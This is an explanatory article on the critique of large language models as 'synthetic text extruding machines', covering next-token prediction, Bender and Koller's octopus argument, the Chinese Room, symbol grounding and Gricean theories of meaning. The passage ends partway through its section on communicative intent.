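# Language models as "synthetic text extruding machines": the argument that fluent text shows neither meaning nor intent

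## How a language model produces text, and where the phrase comes from

"Synthetic text extruding machine" is a critical name for a large language model, the type of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna use it in *The AI Con* (2025), their book against what they regard as hype about artificial intelligence. Synthetic text is text that a machine produces. To extrude a material is to force it through a shaped opening, as factories do with plastic. The name describes a system that takes in huge collections of text and puts out more text that looks like it, with no thought behind it and nothing to communicate.

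The phrase "synthetic text extruding machines" is mocking, but there is a serious argument behind it: fluent text is no evidence that the system producing it understands or intends anything, and readers who sense a mind in the text are projecting it. Many researchers and philosophers reject some part of this argument. Some hold that a system can learn meaning from text alone. Others point to what experimenters have found inside trained models, or to the further training, images and tools that current products have. The two sides largely agree on the basic mechanism by which language models produce text.

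### Predicting the next token

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far. These pieces, called tokens, can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A common word such as "cat" is usually one token, while a rarer one may be split into two or three.

Take an invented case. After the words "The cat sat on the", suppose that a model gives "mat" a probability of 0.5, "sofa" 0.3 and "moon" 0.2. (A real model spreads its probability over many thousands of tokens, most of which get next to nothing.) The probability of a longer stretch of text is the product of such steps. If the model gives "and" a probability of 0.4 once "sofa" is in place, then "sofa and" has a probability of 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12. In general, for a text of n tokens,

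P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". This is an identity of probability theory, with no approximation in it. The last token of a long document still depends, in the formula, on every token before it. How much of that dependence a model captures is another matter, and it is where old and new models differ most.

A language model is also trained by predicting the next token. Its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, start with random values, so its first predictions are useless. The training program then runs through an enormous quantity of existing text. At each position, the network computes probabilities for the next token, and the program checks which token actually comes next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. If the network gave "sofa"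 a probability of 0.3 and the text continues with "sofa", the loss is −ln 0.3, about 1.20. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, which here makes "sofa" a little more probable after those words.

The average loss is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose the sentence continues with "mat" half the time, "sofa" three times in ten and "moon" twice in ten. The model above then has an average loss of about 1.03. A model that put 0.8 on "mat" and 0.1 on each of the others would average about 1.26, because it would incur a heavy penalty whenever the next word was "sofa" or "moon". Training therefore favours well-calibrated prediction of text. The loss depends only on the model's probabilities and the word that follows, not on any real cat, so it is the same whether the sentence comes from a truthful letter,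 a lie or a nursery rhyme. But the loss doesn't determine what sort of computation inside the network produces the prediction, and much of the later dispute is about that question.

To produce text, software runs the trained model in a loop. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes again from the longer text. Before each draw, the software can adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature (T). It raises each probability to the power of 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability, so 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and after rescaling about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

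| Next token | Model's probability | Loss if the text has this token | Chance of being drawn at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| sofa | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.24 |
| moon | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.11 |

(The last column adds up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding.) As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of drawing "mat" approaches 1. Above 1, the probabilities become more even, and "moon" becomes more likely. The random draw is why a chatbot can word its answers to the same question differently, and it is what "stochastic" refers to in "stochastic parrot".

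### From scoring text to writing it

The idea is much older than chatbots. James Gleick's review of *The AI Con*, titled *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists, Tireless Bullshitters, and Persuasive Imposters*, opens with a 1950 experiment by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon chose a passage from a book of detective stories and asked his wife Betty, a mathematician, to guess it letter by letter. He corrected each wrong guess before she went on, and she got 69 percent of the letters right. Shannon took this figure as a measure of how much speakers know about the statistics of English without having studied them.

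*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) dates working language models to the early 1980s, when they were components of systems for speech recognition, translation and document classification. For a long time the standard type was the n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words before it, usually five or fewer. The Transformer, the network design behind today's models, takes in much longer stretches of text and keeps improving as developers add parameters and data. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes of text.

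As language models grew, their use also changed. A speech recogniser that cannot tell from the sound alone whether somebody said "ice cream" or "I scream" can use a language model to estimate which is more likely in that sentence. The model only ranks guesses at what a person said. Bender, in slides for a talk to a medical audience in November 2023, describes the turn to generative AI as a change of question, from which string is more plausible to what word comes next. Both uses rely on the same kind of probabilities, but generated text need not be a guess at anything a person said.

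eCampusOntario's *Do ChatBots have Language?*, a chapter of an open linguistics textbook, gives a homely illustration. Somebody asks a chatbot for a recipe with foraged mushrooms. The word "recipe" makes a list of ingredients followed by steps likely, and "mushroom" makes eggs, cheese and onions likelier than icing and sprinkles, so an omelette comes out and not a cupcake. The textbook adds that the model does not know that mushroom cupcakes would be disgusting. That is a further claim. The description of the mechanism is common ground, whereas the denial of knowledge needs an argument, and it is easy to slide from one to the other because they so often turn up in the same sentence.

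Commercial chatbots are also more than plain next-token predictors. After the first round of training, developers use post-training to train the model further on people's examples of good answers, on ratings of its output, or on tasks with checkable results, such as writing a program that has to pass its tests. Gleick describes the large and often badly paid workforce that marks outputs as good or bad, checks facts and labels data for this training. Many models also accept images, which an added component converts into lists of numbers that the network processes together with those for the text. To use a tool, the model outputs a request in an agreed format, say for a web search or a calculation. Other software carries out the request, and the result is added to the text from which the model computes its next token. The output still comes one token at a time from a set of probabilities, but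 imitation of existing text is no longer the only thing that shaped those probabilities.

### "Open the window!"

The argument against these systems rests on distinctions from linguistics. Bender and Koller (2020) set them out most carefully in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). One of their examples is the sentence "Open the window!"

The form of the sentence "Open the window." is what anyone can observe of it, whether as sound in a kitchen, hand movements in a signed language, or sixteen characters in a file. Its standing meaning is what it conventionally means in English, regardless of who says it or where, which is roughly that the person addressed is to see to it that a certain window is open. Its communicative intent is what a particular speaker means to convey or bring about by saying it on a particular occasion. The intent can differ while the form and standing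 meaning stay the same. A cook with a burning pan wants the smoke out, while a host whose guest has just lit a cigarette may be hinting that the guest should put it out.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M, a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people can use it to evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. A second relation, C, pairs each expression with its standing meaning s. A listener normally uses her knowledge of English to get from the words to s, then works out i from s, the situation, and her guesses about the speaker's state of mind. This second step can take a lot of inference. In an example they borrow from the psychologist Herbert Clark, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon" for the camera, and the sitter has to work out that this means tucking a hand inside a coat.

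Both relations connect expressions to something outside language. Intents are about windows, bank accounts or imaginary worlds, and Bender and Koller require even a standing meaning to have some interpretation, such as a way of testing a sentence for truth against a model of the world. Training text contains only expressions (e). Their conclusion nearly follows from these definitions, so some opponents dispute the definitions. A philosopher who thinks a word's meaning depends at least partly on its conceptual role, the part it plays in inference with other words, will not accept that all meaning has to come from outside language.

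### From the parrot to the extruder

The argument is older than both nicknames. According to the essay *To Dissect an Octopus*, it grew out of a quarrel on Twitter in 2018. Bender and Koller published it in July 2020 in a paper that won a prize at the main conference in computational linguistics. The paper's immediate targets were researchers' claims that their models "comprehend" text or "recall" facts, and Google's public claim that its model BERT could understand the intent behind a search. Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on form has in principle no way to learn meaning, and they illustrated the point with a story about a clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable. They used the term "language model" only for systems trained solely to predict strings, so their claim as stated applies only to those systems.

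That same month, two philosophers compared machines to parrots in the Daily Nous symposium *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*. Regina Rini predicted that people would soon not bother to check whether they were dealing with a fellow human or "an all-electronic statistical parrot". Her view of GPT-3 was milder than that label suggests. She considered it a statistical abstraction from the writing of millions of minds, neither a mind itself nor quite a machine. She also described its prose as spurting from a funnel, an image close to the later "extruding". Justin Khoo's view was closer to Bender's. He wrote that bots speak only as parrots do, stringing symbols together with no communicative intentions and no knowledge of what the symbols express.

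The phrase "stochastic parrot" dates from March 2021. Most of the paper by Bender and colleagues is about the energy that large models consume, training sets too big for anyone to document, and the prejudices that models absorb from them. The phrase appears in a short passage on why machine text seems coherent, which defines a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and without any reference to meaning. This description of the mechanism was only partly right even then. It fits an n-gram model fairly well, since that works from counts of short word runs. A Transformer computes new probabilities at every step from its parameters, and although it can reproduce passages of its training data, it need not do so. "Haphazardly" is also a strange word for a process that training has tuned to predict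 each token as closely as possible. The claim about meaning does not depend on this description of the mechanism and needs a separate argument.

A dispute at Google made the paper famous. Google ordered Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two of its authors and the leaders of the company's Ethical AI team, to take their names off it. They refused, and Gleick writes that they then "resigned or were fired". Bender (2026), in *Stochastic Parrots*, a retrospective five years on, says that Google fired them. As a linguist, she is interested in how new phrases develop, and she has followed this one on social media from the start. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied on Twitter, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u." In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, Bender answers that people do pick up phrases from one another, but reuse them because the phrases mean something to them and because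 they have something to communicate.

Bender was already using the phrase "synthetic text extruding machines" in late November 2023, in a thread criticizing a Reuters story about a supposed breakthrough at OpenAI. In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna regard "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term and offer this phrase among several alternatives, including "synthetic media machines" for systems that generate text and images, and ruder names such as "mathy maths". The phrase rests on a comparison on page 31 of the book. According to the review in Green Social Thought, the book likens the process to extruding plastic, with complicated machinery forcing collections of language through to make a product that looks like language but has no human thinking behind it.

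Replacing the parrot with a machine removes the image of a living animal that may want something. Curmudgucation's *In Praise of Extruding AI* (2025), a blog post by an admirer of the book, praises the verb "extrude" because it doesn't imply a person, as nearly every other English word for putting words together does, including "write", "compose" and "tell". Anyone who describes a chatbot in ordinary English has therefore already conceded that it has a mind.

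The extrusion metaphor fits the process in some ways but not others. A language model does produce text one token after another, by the same procedure whatever the subject, and the quality of the text does depend on the training data, much as a plastic product depends on its raw material. But in a plastics factory, the pellets that go in become the product. A language model's training text is mostly used to set the parameters before anyone uses the model, and the input it then processes is the user's prompt. If anything, the training text has shaped the die, the part of an extruder that gives the plastic its form. How much structure the parameters have is therefore an open question, and comparing them to a nozzle tends to make it seem settled too early.

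### Three claims in one phrase

To call a language model a "synthetic text extruding machine" is to make at least three claims, each of which needs its own support. The first, which Bender and Koller argue for, is that a system trained only on text has no access to what the text is about. The second is that a model wants nothing when it outputs "Open the window!", whereas a person who writes those words wants something. Bender and colleagues therefore say that the model's text is not grounded in communicative intent. The third is that readers tend to imagine a humanlike mind behind fluent text, which Bender and Hanna say is hard to avoid because language is so central to how people understand one another.

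The 2020 paper defines meaning as a relation between expressions and intents, so its claims about meaning and intent are closely linked. But a sentence also has a standing meaning, the one it always has in its language, which doesn't depend on the intent of whatever produces it. When a loudspeaker on a railway platform plays a recording telling passengers to mind the gap, the loudspeaker intends nothing, yet the sentence has its usual English meaning and the passengers step over the gap. A critic will answer that somebody at the railway company did intend the warning, while often nobody intends what a chatbot's sentence says. That may be so, but it would show only that the text lacks a speaker, not that the words lack a meaning or that the system has learned nothing about it.

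The claim about readers is psychological, and it could be true even if the other two were false. It weakens the evidence from people's strong impression that a chatbot has a mind, because they would get that impression whether or not the chatbot had one. It cannot establish that no mind or meaning is there. eCampusOntario likens the habit to pareidolia, the tendency to see faces in anything roughly face-shaped. People see faces in electrical sockets as well as on other people, so seeing a face doesn't settle whether one is there.

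## The argument that text alone gives no access to meaning

Bender and Koller wrote *Climbing towards NLU* partly to end the arguments on Twitter about whether language models understand. One argument, Bender told Quanta Magazine (2025), was about a plan to use BERT to fill in the redacted passages of the Mueller report, the US special counsel's report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. Koller suggested settling the matter with a peer-reviewed paper, but Bender says the paper did not settle it.

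A system that trains only on form, they argue, "has a priori no way to learn meaning". The words "a priori" make this a claim about every possible system of the kind. If it is right, a bigger network or a thousand times more text would make no difference, and nobody needs to run an experiment to find that out. On the paper's definitions of meaning and understanding, the argument goes roughly as follows:

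1. Meaning is the relation M ⊆ E × I between expressions (E) and communicative intents (I), and intents concern something other than language.
2. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it.
3. The training data of a language model contain members of E and nothing else.
4. A learner who sees only members of E, and doesn't already know the language, cannot work out which intents go with which expressions.
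5. Such a learner therefore cannot learn M, and cannot understand.

Bender and Koller can define their terms as they choose, and their statement about training data was true of BERT and GPT-2, the models they mainly had in mind. Their argument therefore depends on whether expressions alone can reveal the intents that go with them. They offer no proof that expressions can't, relying instead on thought experiments and on research suggesting that infants do not learn a language from television alone. Researchers who derive word meanings from word statistics often cite Wittgenstein's remark that the meaning of a word is its use in the language. Bender and Koller reply that use is what people do with words in the world, while a collection of text records only which words appeared near each other.

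### The octopus

A and B, both fluent in English, are stranded on separate uninhabited islands. Earlier visitors left telegraphs connected by an underwater cable, and A and B pass the time by typing messages to each other. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus that lives on the sea floor and can't see either island, taps the cable. O knows no English at first but is extremely good at finding statistical patterns. After listening long enough, it can predict B's replies to A with great accuracy, and it has noticed that some words appear in similar contexts and can often replace one another. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

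At first nothing goes wrong, because A and B have mostly exchanged remarks about their days. In the version Bender used to teach *Linguistic semantics and NLP* at the University of Washington, one islander admires a sunset and the other says it's like a lava lamp. Such chat mainly keeps the islanders company. It has to be coherent, but nothing on the island depends on it, so O can keep it up without knowing what a sunset is. Bender and Koller therefore concede that a system with no access to meaning could hold a fluent and coherent conversation, though people often think they deny this.

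Next A invents a coconut catapult. She sends B detailed instructions for building one, and asks how it went and what could be better. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to, so it couldn't build the catapult even with the materials. But it remembers how B answered similarly worded messages, perhaps ones about mangoes and nails, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied. If she is, Bender and Koller say, it is because she supplies all the meaning herself, by assuming that the sender is B and that B means something, and then figuring out what. The episode is meant to separate knowing that two words behave alike from knowing what either refers to. It also shows that a listener's satisfaction proves little about whoever sent the reply.

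Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks B how to make a weapon out of them. She needs a plan that would work with actual sticks on an actual bear, so praise won't help, and the islanders have never discussed such a situation. Bender and Koller hold that O can't come up with a plan unless it can connect the words to the things they refer to. A would then discover that O was impersonating B, they write, if the bear didn't eat her first. In Bender's slides, GPT-2 supplies O's replies, and it answers "You're not going to get away with this!" when A says that all she has is a stick.

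Later models do much better, and in 2023 a student in Bender's class pointed out that GPT-4 gave more sensible advice about the bear. How much this matters depends on the story's purpose. Julian Michael, who was a doctoral student at the University of Washington when the paper appeared, argues in *To Dissect an Octopus* that the story illustrates the claim and was never meant to test it. Bender made a similar argument in the conference's online chat, writing that the point was what O's input lacks, not really whether O could fool A.

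But Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", and Koller repeated in the chat that unrestricted conversation would eventually expose it. This prediction is very hard to refute, since a system that has passed a hundred tests may still fail the next one. Michael warns both sides that fluent output easily fools people, which gives skeptics reason to distrust any particular success, but that distrusting every success means ignoring evidence.

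The bear attack is also a poor test of understanding meaning specifically. Working out how to fight off a bear with sticks takes reasoning and invention, as Bender and Koller acknowledge in passing, and many fluent English speakers would have nothing useful to suggest. If O failed, we wouldn't know which ability it lacked.

Bender and Koller anticipate the objection that enough text would cover every case. They answer that people keep forming new intents about a changing world, so the octopus would have to memorize "infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". This rules out an octopus that works by looking up stored responses, but nothing in the thought experiment rules out one that generalizes from the cases it has seen to new ones.

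### Java, photographs and a library in Thailand

The octopus example leaves a lot of room to argue about what B would have said in the emergency, so Bender and Koller add a simpler case about the programming language Java. They imagine training a model of any type, for any length of time, on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a huge public store of programs. The model receives only the code, with no compiler and no record of what any program does when run. It is then given a program and asked for the output.

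The next slide in Bender's class reads "That's not fair!", and she agrees. She wants students to notice that the test is unfair because the training data never include what the machine is supposed to do, given the code, which in the case of Java is the meaning. Java is a good choice because its meaning is so exact. It contains no hints, as "Open the window!" may, and no speaker's mood to guess at. Yet the line `x = 2 + 3` doesn't state that x will be 5, and someone who had never seen a program run might wonder why the plus sign couldn't stand for subtraction.

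A companion example makes the same argument for English. A model is trained on a large amount of text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing connecting the two. It is then shown a picture and asked how many of the dogs in it are jumping. The model may have learned to group similar photographs, and it may have learned that "dog" is used like "cat", but nothing in its training linked the word "dog" to images of dogs.

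In *ChatGP-why*, slides for a talk to students, Bender (2023) asks the listener to imagine being in the model's place, as a visitor to the National Library of Thailand who cannot read Thai. The visitor has unlimited time and food but nobody to talk to, and every book that contains pictures or writing in another script has been removed. Bender asks whether she could learn Thai. People tend to suggest an illustrated encyclopedia or scientific articles with English words in them, but the library no longer has these. She could look for the most common sequences of characters and guess that they are grammatical elements, like "the" or "-ing" in English. She would then learn something about the grammar but nothing about what any book is about. She could also look for a book whose layout shows that it is a translation of one she knows well. This might work, but only because she already knows what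 happens in the book. Bender concludes that the only strategies that succeed are those that bring in information from outside.

The library is easier to imagine than the sea floor, but the visitor's situation differs from a model's in two ways. She already has a language and a lifetime's experience of food, weather and other people, so she can guess that a library holds cookery books and that recipes contain lists. A model begins with none of this, which puts it at a disadvantage. But she can't tabulate how every word in a million books occurs with every other, which is more or less what training a model does. Readers may find her task hopeless partly because of the limits of human memory and patience, which are not what the argument is about.

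### The Chinese Room and the dictionary

Many readers take the octopus for a new version of the Chinese Room, a thought experiment the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules, and passes out other shapes that form excellent answers. To the people outside, the room seems to contain a fluent speaker, but the man still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing the man isn't doing, so running a program can never be enough for understanding.

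The two stories reach the same conclusion about particular systems on different grounds. Searle grants that the answers are perfect and denies that they show understanding, while Bender and Koller doubt that O's answers would stay good. Searle's argument doesn't depend on where the rulebook came from, and presumably somebody who knew Chinese wrote it. O has to write its own rulebook from intercepted messages, and Bender and Koller's case is that the messages don't contain enough to write it. Searle's thesis is about what computation can be, whereas theirs is about what a learner can get out of a certain kind of data, so it would apply equally to a biological learner such as an octopus.

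A standard objection to Searle shows how his argument differs from Bender and Koller's. The objection is that a computer could understand its symbols if it were put in a robot, with cameras and motors that gave the symbols some connection to things. Searle replied that the cameras would only send the man in the room more symbols he doesn't understand. Bender and Koller's argument leaves open whether the robot could understand, because the robot would have the kind of data that they say a language model lacks. They allow that a system could conceivably learn meaning from text combined with other data, to the extent that the other data reflect what speakers intend. Someone who thinks Searle is entirely wrong about machines can therefore still accept their argument.

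A close precedent for this argument is the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Harnad asked how the symbols in a system could mean something to the system itself, and not only to the people who read them. He imagined somebody trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads only to more Chinese words. Someone who already knew a language might manage it, as cryptologists have with ancient scripts, but Harnad thought it impossible for somebody learning Chinese as a first language.

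Harnad also sketched a solution. Some words have to connect directly to the senses, through an ability to pick out the things they name, but the rest can be learned from descriptions. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from being told that it's a horse with stripes, without ever having seen one. If so, perhaps only a small part of a vocabulary needs a direct connection to the senses, and whether text can supply meaning becomes a matter of degree.

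### Does it follow from the definitions?

In *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott calls Bender and Koller's position "axiomatic rejection". On this view, understanding requires a link to something outside language, so a system without one doesn't understand, and no behavior could show otherwise. Trott contrasts this with a "duck test", by which a system that acts in every way as though it understands does understand.

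The label is fair to some of what Bender has said. According to Michael, she has argued that it is a category error to ascribe an understanding of meaning to a system that has only seen form. But the paper defines understanding as recovering i from e, which a learner could conceivably do without ever having seen an i. People often infer things they can't observe from things they can, as when a doctor infers an infection from a fever. Michael is suspicious of the step from "meaning isn't in the data" to "nobody can learn it from the data", because statisticians routinely recover hidden variables that are nowhere in their data.

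A little probability theory shows what is right in the step and what isn't. A speaker has an intent, with probability P(i), and puts it into words, with probability P(e | i). The probability of meeting the expression e in a text is the sum over everything the speaker might have meant:

P(e) = Σᵢ P(i) × P(e | i)

A learner who sees only text can learn at most the left-hand side, P(e). Exchanging two intents everywhere on the right-hand side reorders the terms of the sum but leaves P(e) unchanged, so no amount of text could tell the learner which intent is which. To that extent, Bender and Koller's conclusion is a theorem. For example, a learner could find out from text that "left" and "right" are opposites, that a mirror swaps them and that most people write with the right hand, and still not know which side is which.

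It is also limited, because a learner who can't label the intents may still know a great deal about them. Michael's example is the hidden Markov model, a standard statistical model in which an unseen process moves between states and each state produces visible signs. Suppose a diary records one word a day. On wet days the word tends to be "umbrella" or "mud", on dry days "sandals" or "dust", and wet and dry weather both come in spells. If the diary is long enough, a statistician who knows none of these words can work out that there are two conditions, how long each tends to last, and which words go with it. She lacks only the knowledge of which condition is rain, and one yes-or-no answer would supply it. With n states there are n! ways of matching them to the world, so identifying the right one takes about log₂(n!) yes-or-no answers. For ten states that is about 22, regardless of the diary's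 length.

As Michael points out, the statistician had some help, because she assumed in advance that hidden states produced the words. She could have matched the diary just as well with a model that has no hidden states and predicts each word directly from all the words before it. What a learner can recover from text depends on what it assumes about how the world produces text. Matt Richardson, another participant in the conference chat, suggested that quite mild assumptions might be enough, such as that texts tend to report events in the order in which they happened. Critics can object that such assumptions add meaning from outside the text, but no system, children included, could learn anything without favoring some explanations over others.

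### Traces of the world

Michael extends the octopus story to show how much O might learn from text. Suppose O has worked out where every color word lies on three scales, from "light" to "dark", "warm" to "cool", and "saturated" to "washed out", without knowing what any of these words mean. One day it follows the cable up to the beach and asks A to show it something light, something warm and so on. Once she has, O can pick out lavender things, although nobody has ever shown it one. Michael says O learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land", and it's hard to see another answer. O would have learned no more from hearing the word after the visit than it did from hearing it before.

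Bender partly conceded this. She wrote in the chat that language is not random and that its patterns contain a lot of information, so a learner who gets a "toe hold" somewhere can in principle combine it with the structure to get "a long ways". She added that she didn't want to say this was easy or that such systems existed, and Michael notes that "a long ways" may not mean understanding. Still, if a small amount of contact with the world can give a learner access to a large amount of meaning already latent in the text, then it matters a good deal how small that amount can be, and the claim that form gives no way to learn meaning doesn't cover a learner who has that contact.

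The history of decipherment suggests that a little outside knowledge can be enough to get from text to meaning. In the 1940s the classicist Alice Kober studied Linear B, a Bronze Age script from Crete and mainland Greece, and showed from the patterns of signs alone that its words had changing endings. Michael Ventris built on her work by arranging the signs in a grid according to which ones seemed to share a consonant or a vowel, without knowing how any of them sounded. In 1952 he guessed that a few words were the names of Cretan towns, and this led to the decipherment of much of the rest, because the language turned out to be Greek. Bender would rightly say that the town names and the knowledge of Greek came from outside the tablets, but the town names would have been of little use without the grid, which Ventris derived from the tablets themselves.

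Text may even contain clues to its own meaning. After hearing from critics, Bender and Koller acknowledged in their paper that the Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether a program gives the right result. They replied that a learner could use these only if its developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret them, which would amount to partial grounding. Michael doesn't think the learner would need equipping. A typical test looks like `assertEquals(add(2, 3), 5)`. A model trying to predict the next token after `assertEquals(add(2, 3), ` does best if it works out 2 + 3, and no one has to tell it that the line is a test. Code also contains less direct clues. For instance, programs nearly always look up items in a list by numbers within the list's length, which constrains what the program's arithmetic can be doing.

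Michael therefore has the stronger argument about Java, at least about what is possible in principle, because unit tests pair programs with their results in plain text. English is a harder case. A file can contain the result of running `add(2, 3)`, which is itself a symbol, but it can contain only people's reports about bears, not the bears themselves. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, a formal study of how much can be learned from such indirect evidence, finds that a learner can use assertions to reproduce relations such as sameness of meaning, provided the language meets a strong condition.

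Reports are also skewed because people mention what is unusual and leave out what everybody knows. The phrase "black sheep" is more common than the color of sheep would suggest, and some text describes pigs flying. In experiments that Michael discusses, Allyson Ettinger gave BERT the sentence "A robin is not a _____", and the two words it ranked most likely were "robin" and "bird". It had done well with "A robin is a _____", ranking "bird" first. Michael's charitable reading is that a model that predicts what people write won't necessarily favor true statements, and that BERT might represent the facts about robins without using them here.

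The same observation supports Bender and Koller in a different way. A model that answers questions correctly may be reproducing facts, or what encyclopedias tend to report, or what most people believe, or what American schools teach. These usually agree, but not always, and Michael sees no reason to think that the model treats facts differently from the rest. Unit tests have the same weakness. Programmers choose which results to check, and if they choose systematically, a learner might be unable to separate their habits from the rules of Java. Text contains traces of the world mixed with traces of the people who wrote it, and separating the two may require something other than text.

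### Some meaning or none

"No way to learn meaning" could mean no way to learn all of it or no way to learn any of it. The thought experiments about left and right, or about which weather is rain, support only the first reading. Bender and Koller's own replies to objections are also milder than their headline claim. They write that BERT has probably learned something about meaning, in the sense that it has an incomplete but potentially useful reflection of it, and they count similarity between words as this kind of reflection. Four years later, in *What we can do with what we know about how language works*, Bender was starker. She told her audience that the distribution of words in text gives a clue to which words are similar, as well as lots of other information such as people's biases, but "nothing like understanding". She called it obvious that these models do not understand.

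Both statements can be true, since a model might reflect a good deal of meaning without ever recovering an intent. But the definition of understanding applies to one expression at a time, so a system could meet it for some expressions and not for others. In the request "Put a comma after 'however'", what the speaker wants concerns a piece of text, and a system that has seen only text has more access to that than to ropes and coconuts. Bender and Koller could answer that the request still comes from a person with a purpose, and that text never shows purposes either. But form is much closer to intent here than in the case of the bear, and an argument meant to hold a priori for all of language has to cover both cases.

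Christopher Potts, the head of linguistics at Stanford, thinks it is an open question whether language models can understand language, and that the answer may well be yes. He told Quanta Magazine that when his group got access to GPT-3 in 2020, he set out to show with a few logic questions that it was a "party trick", and had to admit to his colleagues that it was much more than that. He published an essay on the question that October. *Chris Potts*, a Luohan Academy interview from about the spring of 2023, gives his conclusion that "we have no reason to think that language models cannot". His position is much easier to defend than Bender and Koller's, because they have to show that learning meaning from text alone is impossible, whereas he only has to find a gap in their argument. There is one, because the fact that a model never sees speakers' intents doesn't show that it can't learn them.

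In the interview he went further and said that models were "on the road to true understanding". He cited evidence that they were learning to map linguistic forms to human concepts. He answered the objection that children learn language quite differently by saying that a different way of learning might produce the same result, and that nobody had shown him otherwise. But one of his reasons was that newer models learn from contextual and sensory information as well as plain text, and Bender and Koller had never denied that this could help. Their 2020 argument is about systems trained on form alone, so a model that also learns from pictures could understand a great deal without proving them wrong.

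## The argument that machine text has no speaker behind it

The second argument against these systems is that nobody intends anything by the text they produce. It draws on a tradition in philosophy that explains what people mean in terms of what they intend, and it could succeed even if the octopus argument fails. A language model might have learned, from text or from pictures, what windows are and what it is to open one, and it could still be true that nobody wants a window open when the model outputs "Open the window!"

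### What it takes to mean something

The tradition starts with "Meaning", a short 1957 paper by the British philosopher Paul Grice. Grice noticed that the word "mean" has two uses. Spots on a child's skin may mean measles, but if she doesn't have measles, the spots didn't mean that. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor has miscounted. Grice wanted to know what a person has to do to mean something in the second way.

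An obvious proposal is that the speaker has to intend the audience to believe something. But a murderer who leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene intends the detective to believe that its owner is guilty, and the murderer hasn't told the detective anything. The trick works only if the detective doesn't see the intention behind it. So perhaps the speaker must also intend the audience to recognize what she is trying to do. Even that isn't enough. When Herod presented Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a plate, he intended her to believe that John was dead, and he didn't hide this intention. Yet he showed her that John was dead and didn't tell her, because the head would have convinced her whatever he intended. Grice's solution was to give the recognition some work to do. On his analysis, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends

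1. the utterance to produce a certain response in an audience, such as a belief or an action,
2. the audience to recognize that she intends this, and
3. this recognition to be part of the audience's reason for responding.

A host who says "Open the window!" wants her guest to open it, wants him to see that she wants this, and wants him to do it at least partly for that reason. She therefore needs some idea of what he is thinking, which makes Grice's standard hard for a machine to meet. The standard may be too strict in general, since two-year-olds ask for things and it isn't obvious that they have intentions about whether other people recognize their intentions. If it does exclude them, it is a poor reason for denying that chatbots can mean something.

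Herbert Clark, in *Using Language* (1996), gives the listener a larger part. He treats conversation as a joint activity, like a waltz, which neither partner can dance alone. The speaker makes sounds while the listener attends to them. She presents words and he identifies them, she means something by them and he works out what, and she proposes something for them to do together, which he accepts or declines. If he says "Hm?", she knows that one of these steps has failed and tries again. On this account, meaning something is half of an act that two people perform together, and each has to keep track of the other.

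In *Meaning making with artificial agents, synthetic media, and pollution*, slides for a conference talk, Bender (2024) builds on Clark to separate what words mean from what a speaker has to stand by. Her example comes from a 2019 textbook she wrote with the linguist Alex Lascarides. Speaker A wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it's raining, and speaker B says yes. A concludes that B thinks A should take the umbrella, but B answers, "I didn't say that."

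The standing meaning of "yes" is next to nothing, but as an answer to A's question it publicly commits B to the claim that it's raining. A infers the advice about the umbrella from that commitment and from what people generally do in the rain. B can deny having given the advice but can't deny having claimed that it's raining, even if B was thinking about something else and said yes out of habit. Public commitment is thus less private than Grice's intentions, and speakers can be held accountable for it. If it isn't raining, Bender notes, B is either lying or misinformed. She then asks who or what is accountable when the words come from a machine.

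### A poem written by the sea

In the stochastic parrots paper, Bender and colleagues say that a language model's text is "not grounded in communicative intent", and that nothing in the system represents the world or what a reader is thinking. They argue that this is unavoidable because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Yet readers take fluent text to express the intent of some person or group "who have accountability for what is said", and machine text may have no such person behind it.

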